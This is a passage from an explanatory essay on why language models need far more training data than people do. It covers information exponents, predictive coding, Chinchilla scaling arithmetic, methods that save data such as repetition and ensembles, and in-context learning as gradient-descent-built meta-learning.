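Since 2021, much of the theory has been about an easier problem, the single-index model, in which the label depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. For example, the price of a house might depend on a single weighted sum, z, of 1,000 measurements of the house. The learner has to find the weights, which theorists treat as a direction in a space of d = 1,000 dimensions. They usually assume the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve.

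How hard this is depends on how the label varies with z. If the label tends to rise with z, the information exponent k is 1. If the label is z², it is the same for z and −z, so it has no overall rise, and k is 2. If it is z³ − 3z, it has no correlation with z or z², and k is 3. Formally, k is the lowest degree above zero that appears when the relationship is written as a sum of a constant and the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on.

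For k of 3 or more, training that sees each example once needs about d^(k−1) examples. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, credit this result to Ben Arous and colleagues. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, it comes to a million examples for a problem with only 1,000 unknowns. (All the counts here ignore constant and logarithmic factors.)

Gradient descent needs many examples because its signal is weak at the start. A random first guess overlaps with the true direction by about 1/√d, or 0.03. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1, which here is 0.001, while the random part from a single example is around 1. Detecting a signal of 0.001 in noise of 1 takes about 1,000², or a million, examples. Ben Arous and colleagues assume a small learning rate in their proof, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index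 Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds a lower limit of about the same number of examples for ordinary training.

Other methods need far fewer examples. Damian and colleagues smoothed the loss, so that each step reflects the average slope near the current weights, and needed only d^(k/2), or about 32,000 examples. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier work that transformed the labels before training and needed only about d examples for any polynomial relationship.

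Gradient descent can make such a transformation itself if it sees the same examples twice. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice is enough to escape the limit set by the information exponent. The first step on an example changes the weights by an amount that depends on its label. On the second step, the gradient depends on both the label and the changed weights, so it contains the square of the label. If the label is z³ − 3z, its square tends to be large when z is far from zero, which is a pattern with k = 2 and much easier to detect.

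The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can reach, and for polynomials it is always 1 or 2. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) argues that this exponent determines how much data a two-layer network needs when training reuses its samples. In the example above, reuse reduces the requirement from a million samples to about a thousand. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) adds that this reduction depends on the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the squared label contributes almost nothing and the requirement goes back to a million.

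In this artificial setting, one-pass training uses a thousand times as much data as necessary, which is at the lower end of Patel's estimate of the gap between people and models. A second pass over the data removes this waste without changing the update rule. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so they may waste some data in a similar way. We can't use the theorem to estimate how much, because text is nothing like independent random numbers.

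The theorem also assumes that the learner starts from a random guess. Most of the million examples go into escaping that guess, so a pretrained network that starts with roughly the right direction would need far fewer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a similar count for parities. Researchers conjecture that when a parity depends on k of d positions, ordinary networks need about d^(k−1) steps with a fresh example each time, or 10,000 for three positions out of 100. Larger networks can often learn from fewer examples. When the learner influences which examples come next, as a child does, the information exponent no longer predicts how well gradient descent will do, according to *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026).

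### Learning rules for synapses

Whittington and Bogacz (2017) explain why the brain probably can't run backpropagation in its usual form. In backpropagation, the change to each weight depends on the weights and activity of neurons elsewhere in the network, but a biological synapse, as far as anyone knows, changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. Several proposed rules work within this restriction.

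In equilibrium propagation, the network first settles into a stable pattern of activity for the input. A weak push then moves the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each synapse changes according to how the activity of the two neurons it connects differs between the two patterns. When the push is very small, these changes match those of backpropagation. The rule might therefore explain how a brain could do something like gradient descent, but it gives no reason to expect the brain to need less data.

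Predictive coding can behave quite differently. Each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and the network reduces the total prediction error across all its layers. During learning, the input and the correct output are held fixed. The neurons in between change their activity until the total error is as small as possible. The synapses change only after that, each using local information. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Yuhang Song and colleagues called this order of events prospective configuration, because the activity first moves towards what the network should produce after learning, and the synapses then change to make that activity permanent.

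*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) illustrates the possible advantage with a network of one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, in which every weight is 1. For an input of 1, both outputs are 1. The second is correct, but the first should be −1. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron, which reduces both outputs. For a small step, the second output moves half as far from its target as the first moves towards its own.

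In predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at 1/3, a compromise between what the input predicts and what the two outputs require. At that level it would make the second output too low, so the weight to that output rises. The increase offsets part of the damage, so the second output moves only 0.4 for every 1 the first moves. If the two output weights also learn three times as fast as the input weight, the second output doesn't move.

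Oliviers and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the error and the change in the outputs. A value of 1 means that the outputs move straight towards their targets. For the first step in the small network, target alignment is about 0.89 with backpropagation and 0.93 with predictive coding. In deeper linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, backpropagation multiplies the error by a series of matrices that depend on the weights, which turns the change in the outputs away from the target. Predictive coding also multiplies the error by the inverse of the sum of those matrices, which roughly cancels the distortion. Its advantage should therefore be greatest in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained, because the distortion is worst there.

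To test whether better alignment saves data, Oliviers and colleagues trained linear networks with 20 units per layer and one to eight hidden layers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. Predictive coding learned more from the same number of examples. It also did better in a small nonlinear network that learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. The starting weights mattered a great deal, since under one common scheme for choosing them, predictive coding's alignment got markedly worse as the network got deeper.

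These results count against backpropagation on the narrowest reading of "fundamentally less efficient", because the same network with the same starting weights and data learned more under another rule. But the networks were tiny, and nothing in the results suggests thousandfold savings. Song and colleagues had reported similar advantages when data are scarce, examples arrive one at a time, or tasks follow one another, all of which are normal conditions for an animal. Oliviers and colleagues say that evidence also came mostly from small models.

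Predictive coding is still a kind of gradient descent. Once the neurons' activity has settled, the weight update is a gradient step on the total prediction error. If the cortex works this way, it learns by gradient descent, but without backpropagating a single loss from the output.

The standard version also does nothing about interference between examples, such as the two fruit receipts. Oliviers and colleagues show that multiplying the weight changes by another matrix, which removes the correlations between examples in a batch, solves this problem for linear networks if the batch isn't too large. Every prediction then moves straight towards its own target, as it did for the learner that remembered the first receipt. In a network with eight hidden layers, this version reached the lowest achievable error in far fewer steps than the standard ones. When examples came one at a time, as they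 do for an animal, the simpler version of this correction helped little early in training. Oliviers and colleagues regard the corrections as biologically implausible and treat them mainly as a benchmark for the best possible performance.

It is uncertain whether the brain uses even the standard version of predictive coding. This version seems to need an error neuron paired with each neuron it corrects, and feedback connections that match the strength of the forward ones. Both requirements look too exact for real brain tissue. Predictive coding is also difficult to use in engineering, because the network has to settle again for every example and the error signal fades as it passes through many layers.

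### Better optimizers and Hinton's suggestion

Engineers have also improved the update, usually by reshaping the gradient from backpropagation. A plain gradient step moves fastest in the directions where the gradient is largest, so patterns that produce a weak gradient are slow to learn. Muon, an optimizer that some developers of large language models now use, averages recent gradients for each weight matrix and makes the update about equally large in every direction. Amari's natural gradient, from 1998, reshapes the step using an estimate of how changes to different weights jointly affect the output. It gives perfect target alignment in the linear networks of Oliviers and colleagues, but it has rarely been used in very large networks.

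*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a method similar to Muon on parities in which only a few positions count. Networks that learn these often memorise their training examples early and begin to succeed on new ones only much later, a pattern called grokking. The method aims to shorten that delay, which would save passes over the fixed training set but wouldn't reduce the number of examples. Language model pretraining uses new text at nearly every step, so learning more per step does save data there. But the savings developers claim for new optimizers are percentages or small multiples, far below the gap Patel describes.

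Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, has suggested that it may be better than whatever the brain does. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". The essay adds that researchers have proposed many biologically plausible rules since 1949, and that all do worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. The experiments by Oliviers and colleagues are an exception, though only for small networks. The performance of the proposed rules is also weak evidence about the brain's actual rule, which nobody has identified.

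The essay's second argument against a special learning rule in people is that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, with no sign of a major new mechanism. This counts against a rule unique to humans, but not against one that all mammals share and that people get more out of because they have larger brains and language.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also points out that a model such as GPT-3 can memorise whole pages of text after training on them once, which hardly anyone can do. So gradient descent can store a great deal from a single example. But people need to apply what they learn to new cases, and the essay suggests that too much memorising may get in the way of this.

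Hinton argued that GPT-4 knows far more than any person despite having far fewer connections. This suggests that backpropagation is good at storing knowledge in a limited number of weights, which is different from learning a lot from little data. Llama 2 trained on about 29 tokens per weight. By age eighteen, a person has been awake for about 355 million seconds and has more than 400,000 synapses for each of those seconds. Evolution may have found a learning rule that suits many connections and little data, while engineers have refined one that suits fewer connections and more data. Nobody has pretrained a network of the brain's size on a human amount of data, so we don't know how well backpropagation would work under the brain's conditions.

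## Network size, repetition and the data needed

Large networks usually learn more from each token than small ones, and the brain has more synapses than today's leading language models have weights. People might therefore need less data because their networks are bigger. Natural selection would plausibly have favored bigger brains where the advantage was worth the extra food, since an animal's lifespan limits how much experience it can gather. A company with a fixed computing budget, by contrast, can train a smaller network on more text, and text has been cheap.

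### Synapses and weights

Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a leading model has about 5 trillion weights, a ratio of 20. The ratio is 15 if the brain has 150 trillion synapses and the model has 10 trillion weights, as one recent model is rumoured to have. Both ratios count each synapse as one weight, and nobody knows whether that is right.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions findings in neuroscience that many people take to mean that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of weights. But the essay also gives reasons to think that brains use their connections wastefully. A brain can survive the loss of a whole hemisphere early in life. Chimpanzees have less than a third as much brain as people, yet often seem to rival some people in ingenuity. And if a brain had the capacity of 100,000 GPT-3s, it would be hard to say what all that capacity was used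 for.

Other animals don't fit the theory very well either. If big networks need less data, animals with big brains should grow up quickly. Apes, elephants and whales all have long childhoods, though they may also have more to learn.

Byrnes grants that the brain could be something like an enormous language model, and that this would explain part of its efficiency. He rejects the idea because brains differ from language models in many other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers. If he is right, adding weights to a transformer won't make it learn like a brain.

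### What unlimited size would save

Patel's main argument against the theory uses a scaling law and doesn't depend on how many weights a synapse is equivalent to. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and then use to predict the loss of larger ones on new text. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 13.5%.

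Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula to over 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

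Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, had 70 billion weights and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. With a later set of constants, the formula gives it a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.98. Unlimited weights would remove the middle term. The last term could then double without raising the loss above 1.98, so the model could train on about a seventh or an eighth as much text.

The general result follows from how Chinchilla divides its computing. Training takes about 6ND operations, so raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% costs nothing. It reduces the size term by α% of itself and increases the data term by β% of itself. At the best possible division, called compute-optimal, these changes cancel, so the size term equals β/α times the data term. Without the size term, the data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it was. The data term is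 proportional to D^(−β), so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849), this is 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a published graph and found that the original fit had stopped before reaching the best constants. Their own constants (α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658) give 7.1. Patel's figure is about 10, which, if anything, slightly favours the theory.

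A network 20 times larger than a compute-optimal one would need only 4 to 4.5 times less data. If each synapse counts as a thousand weights, the reduction is 7 to 8 times. Leading models train on at least 55,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in, so size alone would leave nearly all of the gap. By this formula, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 270 million tokens would predict text only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 2 billion. The ordinary model would have around 100 million weights, slightly fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

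These figures apply to compute-optimal models, but developers train many small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. Some were trained on 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. An infinitely large network could match an 8-billion-weight model of this kind with about 80 to 175 times less text, depending on the constants. Part of the gap between such a model and a person therefore comes from developers saving on running costs. This matters less for the largest models. If a leading model has 5 trillion weights and was trained on 100 trillion tokens, as Patel's ranges allow, it had 20 tokens per weight, about the same as Chinchilla.

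### How far the formula can be trusted

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's result for how to divide a computing budget, but Patel uses the formula to predict results far outside the range of the original runs. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs that fitted badly, all with less than 0.4 tokens per weight, whereas a person who has taken in 270 million tokens has about 0.000003 per synapse. The loss in the excluded runs was unexpectedly high, so ordinary training may benefit even less from extra size than the formula implies.

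*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes the model sees each token only once. Someone with little text and plenty of computing power would train differently, for example by going over the text many times. The calculation doesn't cover such training, so it can't establish Patel's broader conclusion that people are on a different curve. It does establish that making the model larger won't close the gap if the rest of the training stays the same.

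Another problem is that equal loss doesn't mean equal ability. Suppose a web page gives the birthplace of a little-known mayor. A model that has read about her elsewhere will predict the town's name better than one that hasn't, which lowers its loss. Even the most efficient learner couldn't work out the town from a person's lifetime of reading if that reading never mentioned where she was born. Matching the loss of a leading model therefore requires knowing many of the same facts, which takes a great deal of text. Learning to reason as well as that model might take much less, but we can't work out how much from a formula for loss.

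### Reading the same text again

The computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%, according to figures that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Developers once had little reason to use data sparingly, but they may soon have to, and several groups have looked for ways to do so.

Repetition is the simplest. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion weights on 44 billion tokens, going over them four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. From several hundred such runs, they estimated how much fresh text repeated text is worth. If U is the amount of unique text and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the equivalent amount of fresh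 text is

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. By this formula, no number of passes would be worth more than 16 times as much. In practice, the loss on new text starts to rise after enough passes, because the model memorises its training text.

In another experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues limited the text to 100 million tokens, less than a person takes in by adulthood. A compute-optimal model that reads this text once has only about 7 million weights. Using 20 to 60 times as many weights and passes cut the loss by more than half, but took about 7,000 times as much computation. Models trained in one pass, which Patel's calculation depends on, therefore learn much less from the text than they could.

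Repetition may also reduce the number of expert examples a model needs to learn a new skill. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over 200 worked solutions with single passes over much larger sets, using the same number of training steps. Models trained on the small set did better on mathematics and science questions and forgot less of what they already knew. This weakens Patel's inference from the hundreds of experts companies hire, at least for reasoning problems.

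### Heavy weight decay and many models

Kim and colleagues tried to find out how well a network can do with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing. They started with the usual method of using larger models and making more passes over the data, but this soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this mainly with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. A weight then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the oddities of a single sentence. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay.

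With this change, larger models did better at every size tested. The usual recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-weight model. Extrapolating to infinite size raised this only to 2.29 times. So at roughly the amount of text a person takes in, going from 1.4 billion weights to infinitely many would increase the text the usual recipe needs to match the result by only about 10%. This is more direct evidence against size as the main explanation than Patel's calculation, although the extrapolation relies on just four sizes of one kind of network.

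Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better. Each network in such an ensemble starts from different random weights and trains on the same text in a different order. Three networks with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. A possible explanation, cited by Kim and colleagues, is that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful clues. To predict the word "umbrella", for example, one network might use an earlier mention of rain and another a mention of wet coats, so their average uses both.

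The best ensemble they trained had five networks with 1.4 billion weights each and did as well as ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 with unlimited networks of unlimited size. They also trained a single small network on the original text plus new text written by an ensemble of eight smaller networks. The single network kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage. Even a network that learned from the writing of another network of the same size did better than its teacher. Neither method added information from outside the original text, so ordinary training must have left some of the information in that text unused.

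Kim and colleagues also report a much larger data saving, of 17.5 times, when they gave an already trained model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model that used 73 billion. But the single model followed an older training recipe that was far from ideal. Smaller batches alone raised that recipe's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the same change might have improved the 73-billion-token run.

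Others have since gone further with small amounts of text. The benchmark *NanoGPT Slowrun* gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens and unlimited computing time, and the lowest loss wins. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total had matched the loss that a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach. Later work in the same setting reports a 12.9-fold saving in data.

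### New exercises from the same text

A network can also learn more from a text if its task changes with each pass. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked words, so the second pass over a sentence hides different words from the first. This might let them benefit from more repeats, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* cites evidence that tolerance for repetition depends on the training task. When text is plentiful, however, diffusion models don't seem to need less of it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla's formula does for the same amount of computing.

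Yang and colleagues (2025) use relationships between documents in a method called Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. They search the training text for related pairs, such as a news report about a drought and a farmer's blog post about the same summer. They then train a network to write one document in a pair from the other, which it can do well only by working out what the two have in common. This network writes new documents, and the main model trains on them alongside the real ones. Models with 3 and 6 billion weights gained up to about 60% of the question-answering accuracy they would have gained from 20 times as much real text. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling of the text, the largest gain is equivalent to having about six times as much text.

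Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on generated grids of cells instead of real text. In each sequence, a different randomly chosen rule determined how the cells changed, and the network had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The grids also worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate one token to another, so the network had apparently learned general ways of finding patterns. A short program can generate all these grids, which makes it more plausible that a small genome could supply a similar prior.

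The table compares the methods. Any multiple it gives for computing is relative to one pass over the same text by a network with one weight for every 20 tokens.

| Method | Scale | Data saved | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 44 billion tokens, 8.7 billion weights | Almost 4 times | None compared with one pass over four times as much text |
| Heavy weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens, 1.4 billion weights | 2.1 times | About 1,100 times |
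| Five-network ensemble (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens, 7 billion weights in total | 3.75 times | About 11,000 times |
| Slowrun ensemble (qlabs.sh) | 100 million tokens, 18 billion weights in total | 10 times | At least 3,600 times |
| Documents written from related ones (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 1 trillion training tokens, 3 and 6 billion weights | Perhaps 6 times | Searching for pairs, and training and running the writing network |
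| Cell grids before text (Lee and colleagues) | 160 million artificial tokens | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Very little |

We can't simply multiply these savings, because the methods' effects partly overlap and the researchers used different baselines. Kim and colleagues' baseline already included repetition, so the savings from weight decay and ensembles are additional. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula for how much a model gains from repeated or paraphrased text. This formula too has a region where more computing hardly helps because the original text has run out.

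A tenfold saving would still leave most of the gap between models and people. If it held for the largest models, it would cut their training text from 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion, still over 5,000 times what a person takes in. Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist with more text, but they tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

However, all these methods still train by gradient descent, and the best reported data saving rose from about 4 times to over 12 times in roughly a year. The ensembles beat what had looked like a limit for single networks, so it would be unwise to treat the present figures as a limit on gradient descent. Patel may well be right that people are on a different curve, but the training recipe could still explain the difference.

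### A proposal for very large networks

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical recipe, which aims to trigger grokking, the late switch from memorised examples to a general rule. The essay argues that ordinary training leads a language model to the nearest set of weights that predicts well, which usually relies on memorised facts and shortcuts. For example, a model can get most sums right by combining remembered answers with rough approximations, without learning to carry digits. Further training in small steps improves the shortcuts but never replaces them.

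To get past this, the essay suggests raising the learning rate until the loss jumps, lowering it, and repeating this many times. Memorised facts depend on precise weights, so large steps tend to destroy them. A general rule is more likely to survive because many different sets of weights can express it. By the essay's estimate, the network would need over 10 trillion weights, and possibly over 100 trillion, because the extra weights provide smooth routes from one solution to another. The network would train on only about 100 million words, chosen for quality and variety.

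Training would take surprisingly little computation. One pass over that much text with 100 trillion weights takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, about 1/450 of the number used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. A large company could afford hundreds of passes. Memory would be the bigger problem, since the weights alone would need 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

The essay predicts that such a network would do badly for most of its training and then improve suddenly at many skills, much as children develop in spurts. It would remember little of its training text but handle unfamiliar and difficult problems much better than current models. It would also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. The same theory would explain why most people forget nearly every page they read, and why some savants who remember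 whole books struggle to explain a proverb.

Nobody has tested this. The essay calls itself speculative and says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion weights, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. It cites Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun as consistent with the proposal, because both found that large networks with heavy regularization (weight decay and other restraints on memorising) can learn more from little text. Kim and colleagues' results are only partly consistent with it, because their single networks had almost stopped gaining from size at 1.4 billion weights. A network 70,000 times larger would help only if the high learning rate changed that pattern.

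A failed attempt would also be hard to interpret. The essay predicts poor results until late in training, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether the recipe didn't work or they had stopped training too soon. It therefore suggests starting with arithmetic, where small networks are enough. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and compare how quickly different recipes improve on them. The new recipe should improve faster, even if it does worse on ordinary sums at first. Researchers could then look inside the network to check whether it had learned to carry digits.

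## In-context learning as the fast learner that gradient descent produces

Repetition, weight decay and ensembles reduce the amount of text that training needs, but a trained network can also learn from its input, often from very little text. Given four headlines labelled "positive" or "negative", a language model will label a fifth by sentiment. If the same headlines are labelled "sport" or "finance", it will label the fifth by topic. People who compare gradient descent to evolution see this in-context learning as the counterpart of human learning, so it matters where the ability comes from and how much the model already knew.

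### Training a network to learn

Take the fruit receipts again, but suppose that every shop has its own prices. A network receives ten receipts from one shop, followed by a new basket, and has to predict the total for that basket. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over many shops:

L(θ) = average over shops of (predicted total − true total)²

θ stands for the network's weights, and the prediction depends on θ, the ten receipts and the new basket. Gradient descent changes θ a little after each batch of shops. Each batch contains only new shops, so storing a shop's prices in the weights would be useless. Training can lower the loss only by finding weights that make the network work out prices from whatever receipts it is given.

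Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The slow outer loop adjusts the weights over thousands of shops. In the fast inner loop, the trained network uses ten receipts to make a prediction. This loop runs in the activations, the temporary numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained transformers almost exactly like this. Each task had ten unknown numbers, which the researchers drew at random, and the network saw ten examples before it had to predict. Ten exact examples are just enough to determine ten unknown numbers, so a network that solves such tasks well is wasting very little.

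Pretraining a language model on ordinary text has a similar effect to training it on a series of tasks, though nobody arranges the text that way. A news report introduces a person in its first line and refers to her throughout, and a page of recipes keeps to one layout. A network predicts later tokens better if it picks up who the person is, or what the layout is, from earlier tokens. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that let the network learn within a document, even though the loss measures only prediction.

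### Context as a choice among known tasks

One account of the inner loop treats it as Bayesian inference. The trained network in effect starts with a probability for each task it might face, and each example multiplies that probability by how well the task predicts the example:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

Suppose training covered 1,000 equally likely yes/no rules. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If each example splits the remaining rules evenly between yes and no, the correct answer supplies one bit and eliminates half of them. After one example 500 rules remain, after five about 31, and after ten only one. Mohri's formula gave 99 examples for a set of the same size because it also covers sets in which the rules nearly always agree, so that most examples eliminate almost none of them.

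Labeling errors slow this down. If one label in ten is wrong, an example supplies at most 0.53 bits, so identifying one rule among a thousand takes at least 19 examples. Adding more rules slows it down little, since a million rules need only ten more correctly labeled examples than a thousand. A network can therefore have learned a very large number of tasks and still find the right one quickly, as long as its training covered that task, because a rule that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples are.

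Some in-context learning is clearly of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts whose examples only indicate which stored fact to retrieve. For example, after "Japan: Tokyo" and "Italy: Rome", a model continues "France:" with "Paris". It learned the capital of France in pretraining, and the two examples only showed that the list was about capitals. The paper also proves that a one-layer transformer with a ready-made store of facts can learn to use prompts in this way from very few training samples. The number of samples needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of facts, and going from a thousand facts to a million only doubles that logarithm.

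However, networks can also solve tasks that were not in their training. Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of regression tasks, much like the shops. Networks trained on few tasks behaved as if no others were possible, and did badly on new ones. Above a certain number of training tasks, the networks solved new ones too, as if any combination of prices could occur. Training on enough different tasks had produced a general method for this family of problems.

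### What the network does with the examples

One mechanism that researchers have found for in-context learning in transformers is the induction head, which copies patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Ms Okafor" and, a page later, reaches "Ms" again. An early layer has marked each token with the one before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Ms". A later layer matches the current "Ms" to that mark and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The network needs only one example of the name, even if the name never occurred in its training data.

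Copying can't explain how a network works out prices. Von Oswald and colleagues offered another mechanism by showing that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, then adds up their values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Before adding, a standard layer uses a function called softmax to turn the match scores into weights that sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues used a linear layer, which leaves out softmax.

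Each receipt's key is its basket, its value is its total, and the query is the new basket. On the first receipt, two apples and a pear cost 9. On the second, one apple and two pears cost 12. The new basket has one apple and one pear, so its match with the first receipt is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and its match with the second is also 3. The layer adds 3 × 9 and 3 × 12 to get 63. If its weights scale the result by 0.1, it predicts a total of 6.3.

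Now suppose that an ordinary two-weight model starts with both prices at zero and takes one gradient step on the two receipts, at a learning rate of 0.2. The apple price rises by 0.1 × (9 × 2 + 12 × 1) = 3.0 and the pear price by 0.1 × (9 × 1 + 12 × 2) = 3.3. The predicted total is again 6.3. In general, with N examples xᵢ and yᵢ, a learning rate η and a new input x, both calculations give

prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

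The true total is 7, so one step gives only a rough answer, but further layers can take further steps.

The construction proves that attention could work this way. To test whether training leads to it, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from random weights. It reached the same loss as one gradient step and made almost identical predictions. Averaging its weights with the hand-built ones did not change the results. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they also learned to correct for the uneven slope of the loss, which slows gradient descent when examples overlap.

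Other researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer can run many algorithms, but that training might never find the weights each one needs. It concludes that training does find a form of gradient descent that rescales each step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained networks instead use a second-order method, which also accounts for how the slope changes. If each gradient step halves the error, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes ten steps. A second-order method can square the error at each step, so it needs only two. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to softmax attention and classification, but claims only that transformers may learn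 the algorithm.

Which side is right matters less for sample efficiency. If the inner loop is gradient descent, then gradient descent can learn from ten examples once the outer loop has supplied a good starting point and step size. If the inner loop is a second-order method, then gradient descent has produced a better learning algorithm than gradient descent. But most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only part of what larger transformers do, and nobody has traced how a language model learns from a realistic prompt in the same detail.

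Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a more general connection between context and weights. They show that a transformer block with a context gives the same output as the block without it but with slightly different weights. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by 3, and that the context raises the input from 2 to 2.4. The output rises from 6 to 7.2, just as it would if the input stayed at 2 and the weight became 3.6. For a matrix of weights W, an input a and a context that adds δ to the input, one equivalent change of weights is

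ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

The equation holds for any context, even one that teaches the network nothing, so it isn't by itself evidence of learning. The equivalent weight change also differs from one input to the next and disappears when the context is removed. But the equation shows that learning without changing any weights is more like ordinary training than it sounds.

### Monkeys, people and networks

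Some neuroscientists think brains contain a similar pair of loops. In the 1940s, Harry Harlow offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After several trials with one pair, he replaced both objects. The monkeys learned the first pairs slowly, but after hundreds of pairs they could use the result of their first choice to choose correctly from the second trial on, and usually did.

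Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works like a meta-learned network. They used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on tasks that included a version of Harlow's. After they froze its weights, the network still learned new pairs after one trial, because its activity recorded what it had chosen and whether it had received a reward. They suggested that dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses in and around the prefrontal cortex until the activity there can carry out a faster form of reinforcement learning. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues argued in 2019 that fast learning generally depends on earlier slow learning.

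The theory makes it more plausible that the brain has two learning loops, but it puts both inside one lifetime. Harlow's monkeys needed practice on hundreds of object pairs before they learned new ones quickly, which is a lot for such a simple skill. If people acquire most of their fast learning in the same way, either the outer loop in their brains must be far more efficient than pretraining, or evolution must have already provided most of what that loop would otherwise have to learn. The theory doesn't determine which, and it doesn't require synapses to follow anything like a gradient.

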